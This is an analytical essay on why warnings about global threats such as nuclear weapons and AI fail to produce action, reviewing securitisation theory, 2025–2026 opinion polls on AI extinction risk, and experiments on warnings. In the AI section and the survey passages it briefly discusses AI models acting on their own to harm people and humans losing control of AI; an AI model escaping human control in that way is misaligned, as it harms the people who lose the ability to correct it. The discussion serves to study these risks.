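Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for the cause in how modern states think about time. States assume that they and the world will continue indefinitely. A warning that humanity could end contradicts that assumption, and so challenges the system of sovereign states that depends on it. Policymakers tend to "eternalize" the threat, interpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. For example, a minister who believes that deterrence can keep the peace permanently has eternalized the threat of nuclear weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this process in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

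If they are right, clearer warnings or more respected speakers will not help much, because the obstacle is the state system. Their account explains more clearly than Sears's why officials who accept the facts about a danger so often conclude that it is manageable. It is less able to explain the Montreal Protocol, which the same sovereign states agreed in the year their climate case begins. They might answer that saving the ozone layer did not require anyone to rethink the state system. But both of their cases are failures, so they cannot show that this way of thinking was absent when an attempt succeeded.

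Lewis-Jones offers a more psychological explanation. He argues that nuclear powers seek "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, and that deterrence has become part of their identity. Disarmament would threaten that identity, so governments keep their arsenals even when the weapons make their own countries less safe. As evidence of the danger, he cites 15 runs of a war game about Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He proposes "common security", in which a state seeks safety by cooperating with its adversaries.

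Identity can explain why states keep nuclear weapons, but it is a poor explanation of what happened in 1946, when the United States had had the bomb for less than a year and the Soviet Union did not have one. Lewis-Jones also disagrees with Sears about what might work. His draft paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* treats deterrence and the survival of humanity as rivals, much as Sears did, but in the 2025 article he argues that existential security can succeed only if states frame it as part of their own national interest. The agreement on missile defences seems to support this argument, since neither superpower had to put humanity before itself.

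A third explanation is that a dangerous technology can become entrenched before most people recognise the danger. Rendall (2026) makes this argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, building on Sears. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, governments had organised their defence around the bomb and it was hard to give up, a problem that scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but would make one much worse if it happened. Each generation enjoys the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones, so keeping the weapons can look like a reasonable gamble to each. Rendall doubts that the public consciously reasons this way. He cites surveys from the Cold War and later in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear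 war had a sizeable chance of killing them, though most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They regarded it as a distant danger that they could do nothing about.

These explanations mostly complement one another. Distrust and Sears's national story explain why the 1946 talks failed, while lock-in and identity explain why nobody has reversed the result in 80 years.

### Whose humanity

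In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question whether success would be desirable. (Corry also proposed the idea of riskification.) They credit Sears with making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left vague, but argue he was too confident that the language of security could be applied to the whole species without carrying over habits from its use for nations.

Hobson and Corry's first worry is about the word "humanity". People who claimed to speak for humanity have in the past excluded those they called savages, and even an inclusive use of the word can hide that some countries create most of the danger while others are more exposed to it. Their second worry is about risk. A threat such as an approaching army justifies emergency powers until the army leaves, but a risk is a lasting condition, so the emergency might never end. As an example of where this can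 lead, they point to Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019, which considers global surveillance as a protection against catastrophic technologies. Finally, they fear that in practice "a global security elite" acting within existing hierarchies would decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it, and that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

The atomic talks illustrate the objection better than any of their own examples. The United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed on behalf of the world a system in which it would be the last to give up the bomb and the Soviet Union would lose its veto. Soviet officials had selfish reasons to refuse, but they could also reasonably suspect that the plan would preserve an American advantage. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, one of Sears's successes, raises a similar difficulty because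 it left a few states with a privilege that they denied to the rest.

Sears had died six months before the article appeared, but he had already conceded part of the point in a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls. He said that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in its attempt to create a single humanity, and that deciding on global priorities demanded "a truly global discussion". This leaves open how to hold such a discussion and what to do if the danger arrives first. A defender of Sears could add that the present arrangement is hardly egalitarian either, because the leaders of a few nuclear states already gamble with everyone's lives. Hobson and Corry show that a claim to protect humanity needs scrutiny of who is making it and who would gain power from it, but they do not show that leaving such threats to national governments is safer.

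### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. A government's decision in one case could easily affect its decision in a later one, as when having nuclear weapons made biological weapons easier to give up.

The verdicts are also open to dispute. Sears counts four successes in ten cases. If the biological weapons ban is a failure, as Belfield's doubts suggest, there are three. Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Taken literally, this removes two more successes, leaving only the ozone layer. Keeping all of Sears's verdicts and adding the limits on missile defences gives five in eleven. The success rate therefore ranges from one in ten to nearly one in two, depending on who classifies the cases, which is too wide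 a range for estimating the chances of the next attempt.

A more serious problem is that Sears defines failure partly by the state of the danger, so he cannot use the failures as independent evidence that weak consensus leaves humanity in danger. Testing that claim would require recording first whether the powers agreed and then, separately, whether the danger fell. The biological weapons case shows that one can happen without the other.

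The most useful evidence in work like this comes from within each case, such as what leaders knew, what they said in private and the order of events. For 1946, such evidence strongly supports the claim that the American and Soviet governments both put national advantage first. It cannot show that they would have reached an agreement if they had thought differently.

### Which lessons might apply to AI

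Truman could offer to place atomic weapons under international control because his government owned the bombs, the plants and most of the secrets. Private companies, however, develop most of the leading AI systems. A government would need legal powers over those companies before it could promise a rival that they would stop or slow down, and it would have to win over legislators, courts and perhaps the companies themselves. Sears focuses on agreement among great powers and leaves out most of these domestic politics.

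Checking compliance is also likely to be harder for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who was ahead. The planners of 1946 could focus on mines and large plants. Data centres are also large and hard to hide, but someone can copy a trained model out of one.

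AI poses a partly different danger from the bomb. A bomb does no damage unless someone uses it, so each side in the Cold War had only the other to fear. Rendall and his co-authors add the risk that people lose control of AI altogether, in which case winning a race would not protect the winner. This could make cooperation easier than in 1946, because a government might want limits on its own systems even if it distrusted everyone else's assurances. But it would first have to believe in the risk, without the kind of evidence that the destruction of two cities had provided by 1946.

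The problem of who moves first does not depend on who owns the technology, so it would arise again if democracies sought agreements with authoritarian states, as Amodei proposes. Identity seems less of an obstacle for now, since no country has spent decades building its defence and self-image around advanced AI. Lock-in is harder to judge. Rendall distinguishes dangers that persist as long as people live with a technology, such as nuclear war, from dangers that end once people have made a transition safely. Many writers put superintelligent AI in the second group because they assume developers need to align it with human interests only once. Rendall doubts this, because alignment may be a long and untidy process, and a solution might not last. If he is right, each further step in AI could look like an acceptable gamble, as each further year of deterrence has. Eighty years of living with nuclear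 weapons are a much poorer guide to AI if developers need to succeed only once.

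## What the public and officials say in surveys

Many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but far fewer put it near the top of their concerns. Rendall noticed the same pattern in Cold War surveys about nuclear war. The share who say AI could end humanity can look large or small depending on the question, and the share who put it near the top of their concerns seems to have grown during 2026.

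### The polls of September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The total was 63 per cent, which the newspaper described as about two-thirds. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, against 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of each group thought destruction almost certain. The two groups differed mainly in how many called the risk "significant", at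 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters.

Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Some 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 per cent thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest had no view. A poll published two days earlier in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

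Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found the month's highest level of concern about human survival. In it, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The total is again 73 per cent. The Reuters poll contains another 73 per cent, the share who thought safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries, so "73 per cent of Americans" from that month is ambiguous unless the question is quoted too.

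A good part of the public's alarm about AI concerns people misusing it rather than machines escaping control. When a Quinnipiac University poll made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. This is compatible with the CBS finding, because someone can worry about both dangers and still think one is worse.

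The public also distrusts the people giving many of those warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe their warnings, and only 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. If the two samples were alike, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these executives but think their warnings of extinction are sincere.

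### What the wording does

Within one month, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI *could* threaten human survival, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity, and 17 per cent thought this almost certain. The same person could consistently belong to the first two groups but not the third. Someone who puts the chance that AI wrecks humanity's future at one in twenty, the median estimate among the researchers surveyed in 2023, would very likely tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned. They would probably tell Public First that the risk was moderate or significant, since it is far worse than any risk they accept in daily life, but would firmly reject "almost certain".

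The three questions measure different things. "Concerned" describes a feeling, and "could potentially" means only that the event is possible. "Moderate risk" has no agreed size, so two people with the same estimate can choose different labels. Only "almost certain" is close to a probability. The 17 per cent who chose it gave a much higher likelihood than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10 per cent was alarming enough to make the news.

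Only the gap between the 63 and 17 per cent figures isolates the effect of counting milder answers, because both come from the same people answering the same question. The ten-point gap between the Politico and Quinnipiac polls could also reflect two more weeks of news or a different way of finding respondents. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question.

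Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reported a Yahoo and YouGov survey from late October 2025. Jain (2026) described a survey from early summer 2026 in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the American magazine The Argument. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered a poll that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026.

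| Date | Respondents (US) | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Americans | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
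| 13–15 September 2026 | The same adults | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Published 30 September 2026 | The same adults | Very concerned | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| October 2026 | Adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

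Most of the variation in the table is much more likely to come from which answers were counted than from fear halving, more than doubling and then halving again within a year. The figures above 50 per cent all include mild answers such as "somewhat" and "moderate". The figures that count only stronger answers lie between 27 and 38 per cent, even though they come from four different polling operations. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans seem to take extinction by AI seriously, and roughly another quarter to a third will choose a milder answer if the question offers one.

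Leaving out a middle option can move a result just as much. In a Reuters poll conducted by Ipsos, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11 per cent thought the impact was positive, and half took neither side. In an ABC poll that Ipsos conducted a few weeks later, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. If the two groups of respondents were similar, most of the people who took neither side in the first poll would have chosen "good" in the second, since "good" gained 31 points and "bad" gained 18. A journalist could cite the first poll to show that AI's critics outnumber its admirers by more than three to one, or the second to show that the country is fairly evenly split.

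Support for a pause is equally sensitive to the options offered. Politico gave respondents two main options, and 48 per cent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. In that poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause probably wanted only a slowdown. An even milder demand attracts the widest support. In the same poll, 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

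### Britain, Canada and continental Europe

Public First asked its questions on the same days in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in each of these countries and the United States, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. An average of 12 per cent across the six countries thought destruction almost certain, so Americans were unusually likely to give this most extreme answer. France was close to the average, at 12.2 per cent. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* adds that 23.5 per cent of the French saw a significant risk and 26.6 per cent a moderate one. Germans and Spaniards were noticeably less worried.

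News reports made these results sound more decisive than they were. In Romania, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that a panic had spread from Silicon Valley to the West, and that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted to suspend AI development. Support in its figures ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. The British figure was 50.8 per cent before rounding, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so even Britain may not have had a majority for a pause.

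People were more divided about a pause if it meant their country would fall behind in AI. Around 53 per cent of Britons and Canadians would accept this if it made the technology safer. In France 42.6 per cent would accept it and 40.2 per cent would not. Half of French men wanted to stay in the race even if it meant taking risks, compared with 31 per cent of French women. Nearly half of Trump's voters felt the same about the United States.

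Two broader surveys suggest less alarm. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) described a nine-country survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, against 35 per cent in continental Europe. These results are compatible with Politico's, because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can feel positive about AI and still see a moderate risk of disaster later. But they make it unwise to generalise about "the public" from six rich Western countries, or from the United States and Britain in particular. British opinion may also have been changing at the time, since YouGov titled its report on one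 week of warnings *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute was sceptical of the Politico poll, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). He saw a familiar pattern of technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it, and pointed out that a third of respondents had never or only very rarely used AI software. People who know AI mostly from news stories about its dangers will naturally mention those dangers to a pollster.

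Chilson is right that many of these opinions aren't based on much, but experience with AI wouldn't necessarily calm people down. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), released that March, found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33 to 27 per cent since April 2025, and that many more used them to analyse data or create images. Trust in the information AI produces hardly changed over the same period. In the survey for The Argument, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Neither finding is about extinction, but both suggest that people can get used to AI without coming to trust it.

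### How people arrive at an answer

Some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they hear, especially if they have no firm opinion. This agreement bias inflates support for any statement that a poll asks people to accept. In the Yahoo and YouGov survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity and 60 per cent thought it likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13 per cent must have thought both likely. Some of them may have believed that AI would help solve these problems before destroying humanity, but others probably found each statement plausible when they were asked about it.

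Agreement bias is evidently not enough, though, to win majority support for every critical statement about AI. In July 2026 researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that 49.5 per cent of Americans surveyed disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2 per cent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. People who agreed with everything would have accepted both statements.

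Many respondents also form an opinion only when someone asks for one. Dessewffy reports that between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or answered "don't know" about AI's merits. A few weeks later, most Germans and French people answered a harder question, choosing one of the labels Public First offered for the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the United States, 22 per cent did not know whether they favoured a pause. That share was 16 per cent among Trump voters and 13 per cent among Harris voters, so it must have been considerably higher among everyone else, many of whom probably follow politics less closely. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 53 per cent of Americans said in March that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, roughly the same share as in April 2025.

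An opinion formed on the spot shows which way someone leans when they first hear about an issue, but it is likely to be unstable. A small change in the question's wording or a dramatic news story can reverse it.

The way respondents are recruited is another source of doubt, because most of these polls use online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. Published margins of error cover only part of the resulting uncertainty. For a share near one half, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. With Politico's 2,064 respondents, this gives 2.2 percentage points, the margin Public First reported, but the formula assumes that everyone in the country was equally likely to be selected. Pollsters also give some answers more weight than others to make the panel resemble the population, which adds further uncertainty.

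The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) includes the extra uncertainty from weighting in its margins of error. Weighting made one batch of 652 respondents only as informative as a simple random sample of about 390, so the margin was nearly 5 points rather than the 3.8 given by the usual formula. If Public First's weights had a similar effect, its true margin would be about 2.8 points. No formula accounts for the possibility that people who join survey panels feel differently about technology from people who don't.

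Some panel members click through surveys without reading the questions. If one respondent in ten answered at random on a scale with six options, each option would gain about 1.7 percentage points from random answers. That would hardly affect a total of 63 per cent, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 6.3 per cent of the French who saw no danger at all. Ipsos recruits the panel used for the ABC poll by drawing home addresses at random, and a third of the poll's respondents saw a high risk of extinction, so the fear can't simply be a product of volunteer panels.

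Who paid for a survey also matters, because a campaign group can hire a competent pollster and still influence the result by choosing what to ask. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans, appeared in the same month as the institute's statement against superintelligence. It describes every respondent as randomly selected, but some came from a panel, so they could only have been randomly selected from people who had already joined.

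### Worry and priority

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they rank problems or vote. It differs from worry, and the survey for The Argument is unusually good evidence of the difference because the same 3,008 voters answered questions about both. While 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did name AI. Roughly one in thirteen of the voters who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. Rounding makes these ratios imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

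The survey's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too strong. Respondents could choose only two issues, so someone struggling to pay the rent may leave out a danger she sincerely fears. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thought the danger stayed theoretical for voters who saw no effect of AI in their own lives. He compared it with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the court did it. If he is right, the low priority voters gave the issue in June 2026 is poor evidence of how they would react to a disaster. Alternatively, many of the 27 per cent may not have believed what they told the pollster, which would fit the evidence on opinions formed on the spot. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

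In a Fox News poll from April, voters' stronger complaints about AI concerned privacy and jobs. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 63 per cent thought AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent thought it helped. On job creation, 56 per cent thought it hurt and 21 per cent thought it helped, while on daily life the two sides were only 5 points apart. The ABC poll found the same order in October, when 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Extinction ranked last among the risks in the published results.

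Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In an NBC News poll from early March, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 20 per cent thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 per cent thought Democrats were, and a third said neither was good at it. No other issue in the poll had such low figures for both parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had also found a relatively small partisan divide on AI during the 2024 presidential campaign. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on whether Harris would handle AI regulation better than Trump, but the gap was even wider on every other issue the centre tested.

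In the NBC exit poll for the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Five months earlier, only 6 per cent had named AI as a top issue. Much of the jump comes from the form of the question. When an exit poll covers issues one at a time, voters can call all of them important, and about 90 per cent rated corruption and the cost of living as crucial or major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin, mentioned in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters strongly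 opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

It is also unclear how much of the 56 per cent concerns AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the exit-poll question as being about data centres, and The Free Press Journal as being about "AI and data centers". If the question covered both, voters angry about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of extinction.

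In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that when asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Even the respondent quoted from that group called for better regulation and proof of safety, and did not mention extinction.

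However, the CBS exit poll found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that a voter can see or a town can refuse. Opposition could therefore reflect a wider unease about AI, even when people cite water and noise as their reasons. But the exit polls do not show how many voters had a catastrophe in mind.

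Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence that AI is becoming a higher priority for the public. Navigator, a progressive polling project, regularly asks Americans about their priorities, and the share choosing AI rose from 7 to 21 per cent in a year. Respondents may have chosen AI because of jobs, prices or children's safety rather than catastrophic risk. Even so, the rise means that the 6 per cent figure from June may not reflect opinion at the end of the year.

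### What repeated questions show since 2023

WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three years later, Quinnipiac University Poll found 73 per cent of adults concerned about human survival. These polls can't show whether opinion changed after the warnings and incidents between them, because the first asked registered voters what they believed and the second asked adults what concerned them.

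The same problem affects claims about party. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see a threat in 2023, whereas in the ABC poll of October 2026 about 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Trump had called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, and his supporters may plausibly have followed him, but confirming this would require polls that repeat the same question.

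The yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup covers the longest period of any that repeat their questions. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. Opinion therefore became more favourable for a while after the warnings of 2023, rather than steadily more hostile.

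Survey results changed little during 2026. In September, 39 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was affecting society for the worse. The August figure was 36 per cent, and no earlier poll in the series, which began in March, had found a higher share than September's. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two polls has a margin of about 4, so opinion may not have changed between August and September. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent expected the reverse, little changed from March. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two Quinnipiac surveys.

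None of these series includes a question about extinction, so fear of it could have risen sharply while people's expectations for their own daily lives stayed the same. The Annenberg panel could help show whether this happened, because Americans on it answered some of the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, before the September warnings, which makes the panel a good baseline for measuring their effect.

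### Officials

Officials' views matter in securitisation theory because officials, unlike the public, can grant emergency powers. But legislators are few and busy, so surveys of them are rarer. In the best-known American study, Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a topic of everyday conversation. The officials expected both benefits and harms, and their prominent concerns included surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government oversight. Democrats did so more consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys.

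The study dates from when AI agents could do very little, so it can't show how officials regard them now. Local officials can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but they have no authority over how a company trains a model. Officials in Congress, the White House and their counterparts abroad do have that authority, and what they say in public may differ from what they would tell a pollster anonymously. The study's most durable finding may be that officials admitted they lacked the knowledge to decide, because a person in that position can share the public's concern and still do nothing.

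### Was the public apathetic?

The high levels of concern in surveys refute the claim that people are indifferent to catastrophic AI risk or find the idea ridiculous. But concerned people can still be apathetic in the sense used here, which is giving the risk low priority or doing little about it. By September 2026, most Americans, and most people in five other Western countries, thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, which suggests that the public was still paying attention.

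Apathy describes the public's priorities well in the first half of 2026. It describes them less well in the autumn, because AI had risen in Navigator's series and, in November, more than half of voters gave serious weight to data centres, at least. But AI as a whole became more important to people, and the reasons they give have more to do with water, bills and jobs than with survival. Someone could reasonably conclude that the public was no longer apathetic about AI but was still fairly apathetic about extinction.

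Surveys are weakest at measuring action, the other half of the definition. None of the polls asked people to give up money, a job or a service they use. It is also hard to know what a nurse or a bus driver who thinks AI might kill everyone could be expected to do, beyond voting and perhaps signing a petition. Another pollster could repeat The Argument's two questions now to find what share of the people who expect extinction also rank AI among their top two issues. That share would be a better measure of apathy than another figure for how many people are afraid.

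## Experiments on what warnings do to people who hear them

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news, which polls cannot do. But few researchers have run experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe, and some studies of the subject had no comparison group.

### Whether talk of extinction draws concern from present harms

When the warnings multiplied in 2023, many critics objected to their likely effect more than to their content. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial from that June, quotes the editorial's demand that people stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics' argument is roughly that public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that a vivid story about the end of humanity leaves less of each for harms that researchers have already documented, such as biased decisions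 and deepfake pornography. They also argue that AI companies may prefer a debate about future systems to one about the products they sell now.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

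Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Only the June study included all three ratings. The extinction headlines raised the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. An average change of that size would result if one reader in four moved up one point. On a ten-point version of the scale, the June effect was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

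If the extinction headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In February, the belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). In June, with a larger sample, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The June p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small decline remains possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

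The article's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a good reason to doubt that it is large. But participants rated each danger separately, whereas distraction concerns what people neglect when they cannot attend to everything. A question that made them choose between dangers would be a stricter test.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. That summary also needs some care, because respondents rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but thought the impact of the two would be about equal.

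### Research money and lawmakers' time

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Surveys of the public can't test this version of the argument. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

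The available funding data give this worry little support. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, gave Buolamwini's organisation $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also more frequent after the spring of 2023 than before it.

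Evidence about how lawmakers and officials spend their time is more mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were a better place to address present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes work, but it is also what critics would expect to see if existential risk were distracting officials from present harms.

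None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Grants for work on bias might have grown faster without them, or the warnings might have brought in donors who would otherwise have ignored AI. The figures are also three years old. Still, when Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong to make the distraction argument. He added that since the executive order, campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe had often benefited from each other's efforts.

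*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps: talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects distract from present harms. Both steps need evidence. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and greater investment does not by itself make regulators ignore bias. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. On this view, campaigners can largely avoid the problem by not belittling other people's concerns.

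Catastrophic AI risk may compete for attention more with problems outside AI than with AI's present harms. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26 per cent of respondents who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The most common reason, mentioned by 36 per cent of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often.

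### A test of which messages would move people to act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages. For each question, they picked the message that would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. This technique is called maximum difference scaling.

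Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

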